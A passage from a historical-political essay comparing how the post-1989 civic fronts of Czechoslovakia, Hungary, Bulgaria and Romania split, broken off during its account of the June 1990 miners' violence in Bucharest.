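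In Poland, the union's leaders and the Citizens' Committee had argued for months over who had the right to dismiss whom. Both sides in Civic Forum accepted the delegates' vote to make Klaus chairman, but they disagreed about what it entitled him to do. His opponents argued that in June people had voted for a broad movement, so 167 delegates could not turn it into a right-wing party four months later. Klaus answered that the right was the only clearly defined current in the movement and that most activists wanted a party. Both arguments had some force, since Klaus had won the delegates' vote but the movement's deputies owed their seats to the voters.

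One of Klaus's advisers, Petr Havlík, explained the next steps to the newspaper *Mladá fronta* on 22 October. Kučera would lose the leadership of the deputies, and three prominent figures on the left, including the economist Miloš Zeman, would lose their committee chairs. Klaus's side would replace the whole council, cut the Prague staff of 120 and abolish the club in which a dozen small parties sat. Havlík insisted that this was no purge and that the aim was to create conditions in which people on the left would "leave on their own". On the six-step scale, the plan was for loss of office (step 2). The old leaders were furious, and on 30 October the two sides clashed bitterly in the council.

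Klaus's side could take over committees and staff but could not remove deputies from their seats. By late October about 80 deputies, roughly half of those elected for the Forum to the federal and Czech parliaments, had joined the Interparliamentary Club of the Democratic Right. The foreign minister, Jiří Dienstbier, gathered their opponents in a Liberal Club in December. *Rozděleni minulostí* reports that the Forum's deputies, who for months had been unable to agree on anything in their joint meetings, found it easier to deal with the other side once like-minded deputies could settle their position among themselves first.

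### Separation by agreement

The quarrel peaked at a congress in January 1991, where Klaus pressed his plan for a right-wing party with registered, paying members. The liberals would not join such a party, and Klaus's majority would not give up the plan. Klaus said that a minority was refusing to play the role of a minority. Havel then mediated between the two sides, who reached the "Lány agreements", named after the president's country residence. On 23 February an extraordinary "farewell" congress adopted the agreements and divided Civic Forum into the Civic Democratic Party and the Civic Movement (Pšeja 2004, *Občanská demokratická strana jako hlavní „dědic“ OF a „agens“ stranického systému ČR*).

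According to a report from Prague by Sorensen (1991), *Czechoslovakia*, the two parties agreed to stay in a coalition under the shared name Civic Forum, headed by Havel, until the 1992 elections. In March, Klaus, his two deputies and two other members of his party took seats on a joint coordinating committee. Members of parliament chose which party to join, and the ministers kept their posts.

| In 1991 | Civic Democratic Party | Civic Movement |
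| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | Václav Klaus, federal finance minister | Jiří Dienstbier, federal foreign minister |
| Seats in the 200-member Czech parliament | 33 at the start | 44 |
| Posts in government | Federal finance, but only a few Czech ministries | Federal foreign affairs and defence, the Czech premiership and interior ministry |
| Organisation | A party with district managers | An open movement that people could join without paying dues |
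| Economic policy | Fast privatisation, with as little state direction as possible | Privatisation and free prices, with more attention to social and environmental costs |

After the division, Klaus had most of the district organisers, while the Civic Movement had most of the well-known politicians and the larger share of ministries. These included the Czech interior ministry and the federal defence ministry, which controlled armed men. Klaus's opponents kept those two ministries for more than a year after he had beaten them, while he built the party that would remove them from office.

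Sorensen, who wrote for a left-wing Australian paper, also reports that critics saw the agreement as an unprincipled coalition to protect the careers of those already in power. Much of the article relies on one left-wing activist in Prague, Adam Novak, but the charge is plausible and, if true, helps explain the calm. Deputies and ministers who wanted to keep their posts until 1992 had good reason not to bring down the governments in which both factions sat. The factions also agreed on much of the day-to-day business. Liberal deputies and communists voted for laws, inspired by Klaus, that returned property to former owners and sold off small shops, while some of the most committed free-marketeers voted against them.

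The two parties had promised to govern together, but in July 1991 Klaus declared their cooperation over. Ministers from both remained in office. The governments stayed together even after deputies were named as secret police informers in March 1991 and the screening law passed that October.

The rhetoric became much harsher. Klaus's party accused the Civic Movement of being vague, too intellectual and unable to run a state. Dienstbier warned voters against a "Bolshevism of the right". Václav Benda, a Catholic dissident who had belonged to Civic Forum alongside neo-Trotskyists, called the Civic Movement "communist or crypto-communist". Yet the Civic Movement's campaign manager, Ivan Gabal, said in the spring of 1992 that if the party won, it would offer Klaus the finance ministry again. Politicians who expect to share a cabinet with their rivals are unlikely to be planning to jail them. *Rozděleni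 minulostí* calls the offer a tactical mistake because it conceded that the economic reform belonged to Klaus.

The election took place on 5 and 6 June 1992. Klaus's party and a small Christian democratic ally won 29.7 percent of the vote for the Czech parliament. The Civic Movement won 4.6 percent, below the 5 percent it needed, and lost every seat. Its politicians, who had led the Czech government and run the country's foreign policy, left office without resistance, and Klaus became Czech prime minister.

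Holding ministries had done little to help the Civic Movement at the polls. Its best-known people were too busy governing to build an organisation, and few of them much liked that work. Dienstbier spent most of his time at the foreign ministry or abroad. The party presented itself as a home for all decent people and refused to call itself left or right, which made it hard to say what a vote for it would achieve. Petr Příhoda, a commentator in a magazine friendly to the party, wrote that only dislike of Klaus's party united it. The Civic Movement thus had the same weakness as the earlier negative coalition, on a smaller scale and with a former ally as the common opponent.

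Politicians from the Civic Movement could start again in other parties. Zeman, whom Havlík had wanted to remove as a committee chair, left for the Social Democrats in early 1992. He became their leader in February 1993 and prime minister in 1998.

Former communist officials also fared better under Klaus than his activists had hoped. On 27 February 1991 his new party published a letter rejecting "cheap anti-communism". The party admitted former communists unless they had served in the Communist Party's militia or worked for the secret police. When the leadership counted them before the 1992 election, they made up 18.9 percent of the members in northern Moravia. The historian Jiří Suk, who co-wrote *Rozděleni minulostí*, concludes that those who had used the anti-communist mood to weaken the Forum's leaders returned to compromise once they had taken over. This matters for purges because a campaign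 against communists in public life would have given Klaus an excuse to go after several of his rivals in the Civic Movement.

### Mečiar and Public Against Violence

Public Against Violence began to lose people before it had won an election. Ján Čarnogurský, a Catholic lawyer who had represented it in talks with the communists, left to found the Christian Democratic Movement in February 1990. His party led the polls in Slovakia for much of the spring. Public Against Violence overtook it just before the June election and won 29 percent of the vote and 48 of the 150 seats in the Slovak parliament. The two parties then formed a coalition government under Public Against Violence's Vladimír Mečiar, who had been interior minister.

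Mečiar soon fell out with the leaders of his front. He wanted more power for Slovakia within the federation, and slower economic reforms because the reforms seemed likely to hurt Slovakia most. His supporters accused the front's leader, the sociologist Fedor Gál, of being too close to Prague. Gál's side accused Mečiar of wanting an independent Slovakia and working with communists. In the local elections of November 1990 the front won about 20 percent of the Slovak vote, behind Čarnogurský's party with 27 percent. Many rural voters regarded the front's intellectuals as strangers, while Mečiar was the most popular politician in Slovakia.

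In March 1991 Mečiar walked out of a leadership meeting and set up a rival wing called the Platform for Democratic Slovakia. The front's leaders, who still had the support of most of its deputies, joined with the Christian Democrats to remove him. On 23 April the presidium of the Slovak parliament, a small body of senior deputies, dismissed him as prime minister and appointed Čarnogurský. Crowds protested in the streets of Bratislava. Four days later, at an extraordinary congress of Public Against Violence, Mečiar's followers broke away as the Movement for a Democratic Slovakia.

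The dismissal was legal, but it badly hurt the front's leaders. By July, 38 percent of Slovaks supported Mečiar's party and 3 percent supported Public Against Violence. The same month Alexander Dubček, the communist leader of the Prague Spring of 1968, left the front, complaining that it had moved too far right. Public Against Violence became a party in October and renamed itself the Civic Democratic Union the following March. In June 1992 it won 4 percent of the vote and no seats. Mečiar's party came first, and he returned as prime minister fourteen months after his dismissal.

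The groups that had led the two fronts after the revolution therefore both ended up just below 5 percent and outside parliament, but the fronts had split in very different ways. In the Czech case, the losers of an internal vote kept their ministries for another year and a half, and the two sides signed an agreement on how to part. In Slovakia, the front's leaders took away the post that Mečiar, their most popular politician, wanted most, and they needed another party's votes to do it. Havel had helped the Czechs reach their agreement. He could hardly have done the same in Bratislava, because Mečiar's supporters held Gál's closeness to Prague against him.

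The two quarrels were also about different things. Klaus and Dienstbier disagreed over how to organise a movement and how to soften a reform they both wanted. The Slovaks were arguing about which country they would live in, and each side suspected the other of betraying Slovakia or the federation. Such suspicion is dangerous because, as noted earlier, people who think a rival's victory cannot be reversed have more reason to prevent it by force.

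Mečiar had a popular following, a grievance and crowds in the streets. He also had an election at most fourteen months away, and polls soon gave him good reason to expect to win it. A revolt would have put that at risk. His opponents had less reason to be confident as the months passed, but they neither banned his party nor postponed the vote. On the scale, his dismissal was a loss of office (step 2), and their defeat in 1992 was a loss at the polls (step 1). The Slovak separation was bitter but no more violent than the Czech one.

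### The winners divide the state

The 1992 election gave the federation two winners with no voters in common. Klaus's party had registered in Slovakia in February 1992, but by May it had only 456 members there. Most of the party's leading figures, including Klaus, stood for the Czech parliament instead of the Federal Assembly, which Pšeja reads as a clear sign that they thought the Czech parliament more important. Mečiar's party had campaigned for a confederation or a complete division, according to *Jak vypadal poslední rok Československa*, a CNN Prima News retrospective on the country's last year.

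Klaus wanted a federation strong enough to carry out a single economic reform, while Mečiar wanted Slovakia to make its own decisions. Neither could govern the common state without the other. They signed an agreement on dissolving the federation in Bratislava during the night of 19 to 20 June. The agreement's German text appeared in Blätter's *Vereinbarung über die Auflösung der Tschechoslowakischen Föderativen Republik vom 19. Juni 1992* (1992).

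The federal institutions then broke down within a few months. To win another term, Havel needed the votes of three-fifths of one chamber of the Federal Assembly and, in the other, three-fifths of the Czech deputies and three-fifths of the Slovak deputies. Slovak deputies' opposition made this impossible, according to CEVRO's teaching slides, *Zánik ČSFR*. In July the Slovak parliament declared Slovakia sovereign and placed its own laws above federal ones, and Havel resigned in protest. The new constitution Slovakia adopted in September was already that of an independent state.

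Over the summer the two sides worked through the political, financial, social, military and diplomatic details, according to the Czech National Archives' *Sametový rozvod* (2021). The best-known meetings between Klaus and Mečiar took place at the Villa Tugendhat in Brno. They had to divide the army, the embassies and the federal property, and mark out a border that had been little more than a line on a map. One participant, quoted by CNN Prima News, remembered the talks as "hard and merciless". A draft agreement on property was ready by 20 November. Five days later the Federal Assembly voted to end the federation, and the country split into two states on 1 January 1993.

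Klaus described this conflict much as he had described the earlier one inside Civic Forum. *Rozděleni minulostí* observes that both times he set a practical party that looked to the future against unrealistic people who moralised about the past. In the first conflict these people were the Forum's intellectuals, and in the second they were the Slovaks.

Dividing the state also changed what the two leaders could win. In the earlier invented example, each faction can expect 50 from sharing power and 80 from crushing its rival. Klaus and Mečiar instead each got a whole government, though of a smaller country. Because they weren't competing for the same voters or offices, neither had anything to gain from attacking the other. But this depended on the federation already having two republics with their own parliaments, governments and approximate borders, and on each leader having won in one of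 them. Neither Wałęsa and Mazowiecki in Poland nor Klaus and Dienstbier in the Czech republic could have divided their territory this way. For a front whose factions live in the same towns, the separation of 1991 is the more useful model.

### Should the voters have decided?

Czechoslovakia broke up without a referendum, and the complaint that voters should have decided is a strong one. The slides from CEVRO list the division of a state among the matters suitable for a national referendum, because it affects the sovereignty of the people. The 1992 election was a poor substitute. Klaus's party had firmly supported the federation, and keeping the common state remained its official policy for most of the year, so Czechs who voted for the party in June had not voted for a separate state. His list had also won only about a third of the Czech vote for the Federal Assembly. Pšeja notes that opposition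 parties accused Klaus's party of claiming more authority in the talks than this result justified, and that some of its politicians were prepared to consider a solution outside the constitution.

However, it is not clear what a referendum could have settled. A majority for the common state would not have resolved Klaus and Mečiar's disagreement over what kind of federation to run, and it would have left the same two parties in charge, with Slovak deputies still able to block a federal president. If Czechs and Slovaks had voted differently, either one side would have had to stay in a state it had rejected or the other would have had to accept a division it had opposed. In a campaign, millions of people would also have been asked to take sides on a question that the two leaders were settling in private.

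Early in 1993 Klaus's party still had firm support, and Pšeja reports that its voters gave it much of the credit for how smoothly the country's division had gone. But this approval came only from Czechs and only after the division, so it doesn't show that the public had consented to dividing. The talks were peaceful because the two leaders had secure majorities and could both gain from a deal. Public consent had little to do with it, and an agreement of this kind can leave out everyone who doesn't take part in the talks.

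## Hungary and Bulgaria: fronts that divided before they governed

Solidarity and the Czechoslovak fronts fell out after entering government, largely over who controlled a shared organisation. The Hungarian opposition never had such an organisation. On 22 March 1989 eight groups formed the Opposition Round Table, where they settled a common position before facing the communists. Each kept its own name, members and programme. Budapest Business Journal's *30 Years of Freedom* recounts that one of the groups, the Alliance of Free Democrats, had issued its own call for such a body but withdrew it in favour of a similar call from an association of independent lawyers. The convenor was therefore not a party that would later compete for votes.

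The groups had little history in common. Writers and intellectuals with a national and somewhat rural outlook launched the Hungarian Democratic Forum in the village of Lakitelek in 1987. The Free Democrats came from more urban and liberal circles, including the dissidents who published underground journals. Fidesz, the Federation of Young Democrats, formed in March 1988 and had many university students as members. The Smallholders, the Social Democrats and the People's Party were revivals of parties that had disappeared under communist rule, as were the Christian Democrats, who joined in June. The remaining members were a league of independent trade unions and a cultural society.

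Some of the older members remembered a violent purge by a coalition partner. The Smallholders had won 57 percent of the vote in the free election of 1945 and then shared power with the communists, who used the party's internal divisions to wreck it. *The Making of a Political Elite* (Bozóki and Karácsony) reports that most of the Social Democrats who opposed the 1948 merger with the Communist Party went into exile, and several of those who stayed were jailed or, after the failed revolution of 1956, hanged. In 1989 some of the survivors still suspected every enthusiastic young recruit of being a communist agent.

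### A veto for every ally

The Opposition Round Table decided everything by consensus, so any member could block a decision. Bozóki's *Introduction* to a history of the talks explains that the groups needed unity because the communists wanted to negotiate with them one at a time. The rule also prevented large groups from outvoting small ones. Members used their veto sparingly, because anyone who broke the opposition's unity would have had to take responsibility for it. They often abstained instead, or said that their "no" was not meant to stop the others.

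The opposition groups' consensus broke down over the presidency after formal talks with the communists began in June. They could not agree whether Hungary should choose a president before or after the first free parliamentary election, or whether the voters or parliament should choose. The communists wanted an early popular vote because their best-known reformer, Imre Pozsgay, seemed likely to win it. Linz and Stepan (1996), in *Varieties of Post-Totalitarian Regimes*, cite a Gallup poll from that June in which the communists had 26 percent and the Democratic Forum, the largest opposition party, had 9 percent.

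Pozsgay also had ties to the Forum. He had spoken at the Lakitelek meeting and got its statement published in a communist-controlled newspaper. During the talks, the Forum came to support the early vote he wanted. The Free Democrats and Fidesz therefore had reason to fear that the Forum, one of their allies, would enter the new system under the protection of a president from the old regime.

By mid-September a draft agreement was ready. The two parties wanted its election law and constitutional amendments, which a veto would have blocked, but they did not want to commit to a deal that left four questions open: when and how to elect the president, what the communist party owned, whether it could keep branches in workplaces, and what would happen to its armed Workers' Militia. So they gave up their veto but refused to sign. In return, the others let them announce at the signing on 18 September,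 in front of television cameras, that they would petition for a referendum on the four questions.

| Member of the Opposition Round Table | Agreement of 18 September 1989 | Petition for a referendum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free Democrats and Fidesz | Refused to sign | Launched it |
| League of trade unions | Did not sign, saying it was only an observer | |
| Smallholders | Signed | Joined it |
| Social Democrats | Signed, but objected to an early presidential election | Joined it |
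| Democratic Forum, Christian Democrats, People's Party and the cultural society | Signed | Preferred to go on negotiating |

The petitioners collected more than 200,000 signatures in three weeks, according to *The Roundtable Talks of 1989* (Bozóki, 2000). In October parliament conceded on the militia and the workplace branches, so the campaign was mainly about the presidency. The petitioners asked for four "yes" votes, while the Democratic Forum urged its supporters to stay at home. On 26 November the proposal to elect parliament before the president won by about 6,000 votes out of more than four million.

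Bozóki argues that the two wings of the opposition had encircled the communists, perhaps without meaning to. The moderates' signatures committed the party to passing the constitutional changes, and the radicals' referendum denied it an early presidential election. This is a fair description of the result, but the result owed a good deal to luck. If a few thousand people had voted differently, the radicals would have lost their allies' goodwill for nothing, and Hungary might have had a popularly elected communist president before it had a free parliament.

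The break was public and permanent, but no opposition group yet held a ministry, so the Forum's defeat in the argument removed no one from office. Unlike in Poland, the parties also had no common property to seize, and each returned to its own headquarters.

### The election, the pact and the taxi drivers

All six parties that won seats in the spring of 1990 had existed since December 1988, as Linz and Stepan point out, so voters were choosing between established organisations. The Forum won about 25 percent of the list vote and 164 of the 386 seats. The Free Democrats came second with 21 percent of the vote, and the Hungarian Socialist Party, the successor to the communist party, won only 11 percent. During a bitter campaign, the two leading parties had accused each other of links to the communists. József Antall, the Forum's leader, then formed a coalition with the Smallholders and the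 Christian Democrats.

The coalition held just under 60 percent of the seats, but the constitution as amended in 1989 required a two-thirds majority for a long list of laws. The Free Democrats could therefore have blocked much of what the government wanted to do. In late April, Antall and the leaders of the Free Democrats negotiated a deal in private. The Free Democrats agreed to shorten the list of laws that needed two-thirds and accepted a rule, borrowed from Germany, that parliament could remove a prime minister only by electing a successor at the same time. In exchange, parliament would elect a Free Democrat, Árpád Göncz, as president. Göncz was a writer and translator whom the communists had imprisoned after 1956.

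A deal like this can run into the commitment problem, but here each side's gains were hard to reverse. Undoing the constitutional changes required two-thirds of parliament. The pact gave the presidency to the largest opposition party, and once parliament had elected Göncz for five years, Antall could not dismiss him. In Poland and Czechoslovakia, by contrast, former allies had mostly fought over posts that one of them could take from another.

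An obvious weakness of the pact was that two leaderships had rewritten the constitution without consulting anyone else, including Antall's coalition partners. Supporters of a directly elected president collected enough signatures to force another referendum in July 1990, but it was invalid because only about 14 percent of voters took part. Linz and Stepan consider Hungary's method of amending an old communist constitution second best, and note that it was still causing political conflict in 1995. But they think that because the process was relatively consensual, Hungary avoided the feeling, common among minorities in Bulgaria and Romania, that a majority had imposed the constitution on them.

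The pact had its first serious test in October 1990, when the government raised petrol prices by about 65 percent after denying that it would. Taxi drivers blocked the bridges of Budapest, and lorry drivers and others soon closed roads across the country. With Antall in hospital, his interior minister threatened to clear the roads by force. Budapest's police chief said he would not use force against the drivers, and Göncz, as commander-in-chief, opposed using the army. The Free Democrats sympathised with the drivers, and some in the Forum spoke of an attempted coup.

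On the third day the government negotiated with unions and employers live on television and agreed to a smaller increase, and the drivers went home. This was the closest the former allies came to a confrontation involving armed men. It helped that the president did not belong to the governing party, but the police chief's refusal may have mattered just as much, and the pact had nothing to do with that. In 1991 the Constitutional Court narrowed the president's authority over the army, so this part of the pact was weaker than the Free Democrats might have thought.

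### The Socialists return, and Fidesz changes sides

Some of the Forum's members complained that too many of the old elite had kept their positions. Antall answered that in that case they should have made a revolution. Hungary had only just passed a screening law when the Socialists won the May 1994 election with a third of the list vote and 209 seats. This was a majority, but they invited the Free Democrats into government anyway. Five years after the Opposition Round Table first met, the Free Democrats, its most radical large member, were governing with the heirs of the communists, and the Forum was in opposition.

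Fidesz had done badly in 1994 and moved from the liberal camp to the national and conservative one. Its leader, Viktor Orbán, became prime minister in 1998 with the support of the Forum and the Smallholders. A year later Orbán, who had taken part enthusiastically in the 1989 talks, said in Vienna that "the less that has remained from 1989, the better". He complained that former communists had kept their influence in the media and had turned public money into private wealth. Bozóki grants that many Hungarians felt robbed by privatisation, but argues that the success of the old economic elite was part of what Hungary had to accept to avoid a revolution.

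In 2010 Fidesz and its Christian Democratic ally won about 53 percent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats. The rules of 1989 and 1990 had protected each party only as long as none could reach two-thirds alone. Fidesz then wrote a new constitution without its rivals, changed the electoral law in its favour and put its supporters in charge of court administration and the media regulator. The Forum and the Free Democrats lost their last seats in the same election. The peaceful division of 1989 had not stopped one of the former allies from dominating the state twenty years later. Orbán's opponents remained free and contested every later election, but on increasingly unequal terms. Voters could still remove Fidesz, and in April 2026 it lost to the Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. Orbán left office after sixteen years.

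### Bulgaria: one name for sixteen groups

The Bulgarian front had a similar formal structure. BTA's *December 7, 1989* (2024), an anniversary notice by the Bulgarian news agency, records the founding of the Union of Democratic Forces as a coalition of parties and organisations, four weeks after the communists had removed Todor Zhivkov. It began with ten members and soon had sixteen, including revived Social Democratic and Agrarian parties, the environmental group Ecoglasnost and a Green Party. According to Country Studies' *The Union of Democratic Forces*, each member sent three people to a coordinating council, and all of them expected to separate once Bulgaria had adopted a democratic constitution and made the most urgent reforms.

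But the members had very few followers of their own. Linz and Stepan argue that Bulgaria had almost no independent organisations before 1989, and that the police had infiltrated the few it had. In the election of June 1990 most voters knew the Union and its leader, the philosopher Zhelyu Zhelev, much better than any of the parties inside it, so the Union's name was very valuable to whoever could keep it.

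The successor party, the Bulgarian Socialist Party, won that election with 211 of the 400 seats in an assembly whose main task was to write a constitution. The Union won 144. It carried most of the big cities but did poorly in the countryside, where it was barely organised. Linz and Stepan judge the vote basically fair, though they cite a harsher account in which local Socialists told villagers they would lose essential supplies if they voted for the opposition.

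The Socialists had won the election but could not govern alone for long. Protesters put up tent cities that summer, and President Petar Mladenov resigned over a remark he had apparently made about using tanks against demonstrators. In August the assembly chose Zhelev to replace him. Refworld's *Enabling Environments for Civic Movements and the Dynamics of Democratic Transition* notes that he needed the votes of communist deputies, who were under pressure from the protests. Later that month a fire damaged the Socialists' headquarters, and each side blamed the other. Strikes brought down the Socialist prime minister in November.

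The Union then joined a coalition under Dimitar Popov, an independent judge. It took the main economic ministries, but both it and the Socialists wanted the interior ministry, which held the secret police files. Refworld's *Political Parties and Groups* reports that they broke the deadlock by giving the ministry to Hristo Danov, a retired lawyer who belonged to neither. They chose him because they distrusted each other, but this also meant that no faction of the Union commanded the police when the Union began to break up a few months later.

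### The 39 deputies and the hunger strike

The Union's radicals blamed the defeat of 1990 on communist connections within the Union's own ranks, according to the National Democratic Institute's *The October 13, 1991 legislative and municipal elections in Bulgaria* (1992), written with a Republican counterpart after both had sent observers. Observers called these radicals the Dark Blues, after the Union's colour, and their more conciliatory colleagues the Light Blues.

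They divided over whether to help the Socialists write the constitution. On 14 May 1991, 39 of the Union's deputies walked out of the assembly. They argued that former communists dominated it and that it no longer reflected what the people wanted. They wanted it to dissolve at once and leave the constitution to a new parliament elected in July. They particularly disliked a provision that made it hard to prosecute former officials for acts that had been legal at the time. Linz and Stepan interviewed some of the Dark Blues and found that they doubted whether democratic procedure should come before justice. Linz and Stepan call them only "semiloyal" democrats in this period.

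The Light Blues answered that cooperation might win the Socialists over to democracy. They also had a good practical argument, since adopting the constitution was the quickest legal way to get rid of the assembly. They had real power because the constitution needed 267 signatures and the Socialists had won only 211 seats. The deputies of the Movement for Rights and Freedoms, which mainly represented ethnic Turks, refused to sign because of the constitution's provisions on minorities. If the whole Union had also refused, the constitution would have failed, so the Dark Blues were right that their allies were making the Socialists' constitution possible.

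BTA's *July 12, 2026* (2026) reports that the radicals mocked the document as the "Dertlilov Constitution", combining the names of Petar Dertliev, who led the Social Democrats inside the Union, and Alexander Lilov, who led the Socialists. On 10 July, 27 of the 39 began a hunger strike in a tent camp in central Sofia, and 21 of the capital's borough mayors joined them the next day. On 12 July, 309 deputies signed the constitution anyway. Prime Minister Popov told the deputies to fight as much as they wished inside the chamber but to keep "peace and tolerance" outside it, and asked those who were absent to come back. The strikers ended their fast on 19 July, after appeals from doctors and relatives and a decision by the Union's council.

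The 27 had called the constitution shameful and their allies collaborators, but they chose a hunger strike, which puts pressure on opponents by harming only the people who take part. They also had a promising alternative to force, because the assembly had dissolved itself on the day of the signing and an election was due in the autumn.

### Competing for the blue vote

By then the Dark Blues had taken over the Union. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, those who had left the assembly dominated national conferences on 19 May and 22 June, and at the second the Union turned itself into a "national movement". The Union's structure helped them by giving every member organisation an equal vote, so a dozen small groups could outvote the Social Democrats and the Agrarians, which had about 100,000 members each. The large parties wanted quotas on the Union's electoral lists that would reflect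 their size. The small ones replied that quotas would destroy the Union as a single movement and give the large parties too much influence.

Each side had reason to fear domination by the other. With quotas, two parties could have run the Union, and without them, groups that few Bulgarians had heard of could decide who got into parliament. Hungary's consensus rule would have protected both sides, but it would also have made it impossible to draw up a list of candidates, which the Hungarian parties never had to do together.

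The losing groups left and ran on their own lists, two of which kept the Union's name with a word added. Opposition leaders went ahead with the split even though, according to the National Democratic Institute's report, they realised it might let the Socialists come first again.

| List in the election of 13 October 1991 | Share of the vote | Seats out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Union of Democratic Forces (the "movement", led by the Dark Blues) | 34.4% | 110 |
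| Bulgarian Socialist Party and allies | 33.1% | 106 |
| Movement for Rights and Freedoms | 7.5% | 24 |
| Agrarian Union "Nikola Petkov" (formerly in the Union) | 3.4% | 0 |
| Union of Democratic Forces – Centre (Dertliev's Social Democrats and others) | 3.2% | 0 |
| Union of Democratic Forces – Liberals (Greens and others) | 2.8% | 0 |

A party needed 4 percent to enter parliament. The three breakaway lists each missed this threshold but together won more than 9 percent, so a joint list with the same voters would have been the third-largest group in parliament. They shared a grievance against the Dark Blues, but Dertliev's party and the Agrarians each believed it had a large following of its own. Altogether, 26 percent of votes went to parties that won no seats.

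On the six-step scale, the breakaway groups suffered an electoral defeat (step 1). The Agrarians had left the assembly themselves at the end of June and refused to sign the constitution. But Dertliev's Social Democrats had worked for its adoption, and they lost their seats at the first election held under it. The faction that had boycotted the constitution formed the new government, and Filip Dimitrov, the Union's chairman and a Dark Blue, became prime minister in November. His government pursued former communist officials with some energy, but not Dertliev or the Greens, who had no seats and were no longer much of a threat.

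Dimitrov did not have a majority and depended on the votes of the Movement for Rights and Freedoms. He fell out with President Zhelev, the Union's first leader, and in less than a year he had lost the Movement's votes too. He then lost a vote of confidence by 120 to 111, according to BTA's *October 28, 1992*, and resigned. In 1994 the Democratic Party and much of Ecoglasnost also left the Union, and that December the Socialists won a majority of seats with 43.5 percent of the vote.

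### What early division changed

Dividing before they governed protected the Hungarian and Bulgarian allies because, when the argument was at its worst, neither side controlled the police or could dismiss the other from a ministry. In Hungary the communists still ran the state in September 1989, and in Bulgaria a neutral lawyer ran the interior ministry in the summer of 1991. By the time one faction took office, its former allies had separate parties and no longer expected a say in its decisions.

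It did much less to reduce the fear that one ally would dominate the rest. In Hungary this fear was manageable because the groups had never merged. The Forum could become the largest party without taking anything from the Free Democrats, and it then had to give them the presidency in return for their cooperation. In Bulgaria the front's members also had separate organisations, but they had run in an election under one name, and most of their voters were loyal to that name. Whoever kept it would get most of the votes, so the members fought over it much as the Poles had fought over the Citizens' Committee.

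The strength of the Bulgarian successor party made the quarrel more bitter. The Socialists had the largest group in the assembly, so every member of the Union had to decide whether to work with them, and those who refused saw those who agreed as traitors. In Hungary, the Forum's ties to Pozsgay caused similar suspicion, but the communists were collapsing by late 1989, and the issue mattered far less once his party had won only 11 percent of the vote. Antall and the Free Democrats could then make their pact without either having to defend an alliance with the old regime.

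A strong successor party also limited what the angriest faction could do. The Dark Blues beat the Socialists by four seats and never had a majority. Any attempt to jail former allies would have needed support from a parliament where their opponents outnumbered them, and it might also have pushed moderate voters towards the Socialists. But the Socialists' strength had this restraining effect only after the election, as the danger of another Socialist victory had not kept the Union's members on one list beforehand.

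In both countries the successor party eventually offered former opponents a way back into politics. The Free Democrats joined the Socialists' government in Hungary in 1994, and part of Ecoglasnost ran in coalition with the Bulgarian Socialists the same year. A faction has less to fear from a split if it can find new partners. But each alliance seemed to confirm what the radicals had always said about their former friends.

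## Romania and Georgia: two fronts whose divisions turned violent

Romania's Communist Party vanished within days of Nicolae Ceaușescu's flight from Bucharest on 22 December 1989, leaving no successor party like those in Hungary and Bulgaria. Most officials who wanted to stay in politics joined the front that replaced Ceaușescu. The front, which was also the government, therefore began with both people who had served the old regime and people who had suffered under it.

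The National Salvation Front announced its formation on state television that same day, while there was still shooting in the streets. The US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1990* describes it as a group of former communists, dissidents, intellectuals, students and army generals. Its council included Doina Cornea, a lecturer whom the secret police had kept under house arrest, and the poet Ana Blandiana, as well as generals who had served Ceaușescu until that week. The leading figures were Ion Iliescu, a senior communist whom Ceaușescu had demoted in the 1970s; Petre Roman, an engineering professor who became prime minister; and Dumitru Mazilu, a former diplomat.

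The official death toll for the revolution was 1,033, according to *Since the Revolution* (1991), a report by Helsinki Watch, part of Human Rights Watch. Most died after Ceaușescu had fled. On 25 December a secret court tried him and his wife Elena, and soldiers shot them the same day.

Helsinki Watch argues that repression in Romania had been too severe for a human rights movement or an underground press to develop. Unlike the dissidents in Prague and Warsaw, who had brought their own organisation with them, those in the Front had no union branches, local committees or party. The Front's leaders took over the structures of the old government and used the contacts and training they had gained inside it, so the dissidents depended on an organisation that others controlled.

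The Front first said it would govern only until an election and would not run in it. On 23 January 1990 it decided to run. Cornea resigned at once and Blandiana soon afterwards. Mazilu also left that week, although a newspaper had just exposed his past in the secret police. Critics thought it unfair that a body controlling the ministries, the factories and the only television station would compete against parties a few weeks old. The dissidents could do little except leave, because there was no elected parliament where they could have kept their seats.

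On 28 January protesters filled Victory Square, outside the government building. The next day coal miners from the Jiu Valley, in the south-west, came to a counter-demonstration held by the Front, and a crowd vandalised the headquarters of the National Liberal Party. On 9 February the Front agreed to share power with the other parties in a new provisional council until the election.

### The miners in Bucharest, June 1990

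On 22 April demonstrators occupied University Square, where many people had been shot dead on 21 December. The organisers included the Students' League and an association of people wounded in the revolution. They wanted to bar from politics anyone who had held power under Ceaușescu, and they called for an independent television station and the names of those responsible for the December shootings. Police arrested 14 demonstrators on the first day but released them when a bigger crowd arrived.

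In the 20 May election the Front won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, and Iliescu won over 85 percent of the presidential vote. There was intimidation and violence during the campaign, and many opposition candidates had trouble distributing leaflets, but with a margin this large the Front would probably have won a cleaner contest too. By June only about 260 people were left in the square, 118 of them on hunger strike.

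The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Mocanu and Others v. Romania* (2014), which draws on decisions by Romanian prosecutors, gives the most detailed account of what came next. On the evening of 11 June, Iliescu and Roman called a meeting with the interior and defence ministers, the head of the new intelligence service and the first deputy president of the Front. They decided to clear the square on 13 June and assigned the Front's first deputy president to mobilise some 5,000 civilians to help the police and army. Two members of the party's steering committee objected, without success.

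Police charged the square at about 4.30 a.m. and arrested 263 people, including architecture students who had been inside their institute and taken no part in the protest. At about 10 a.m. workers from a Bucharest engineering plant arrived to help the police and hit demonstrators and passers-by. In the afternoon, crowds demanding the prisoners' release gathered at the police station, the interior ministry and the television building. Some set fire to cars and public buildings. Soldiers inside the ministry fired 1,466 bullets that day. Ricochets killed three people, among them Velicu-Valentin Mocanu, who was on his way home from work and whose widow later took the case to the European Court.

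Iliescu then appealed for "workers and conscientious people" to come and restore order. That evening a regional railway director cancelled scheduled trains so that miners could have 57 wagons. An engineer who thought the order unlawful cut the electricity to the line. The director replaced him and had the line working again by about 9 p.m. On 14 June, eleven trains brought miners and other workers to the capital, the first at 3.45 a.m. The miners carried axes, chains, sticks and metal cables, and a deputy minister met some of them at the station. At about 6.30 a.m. Iliescu spoke to them outside the government building and invited them to occupy University Square.

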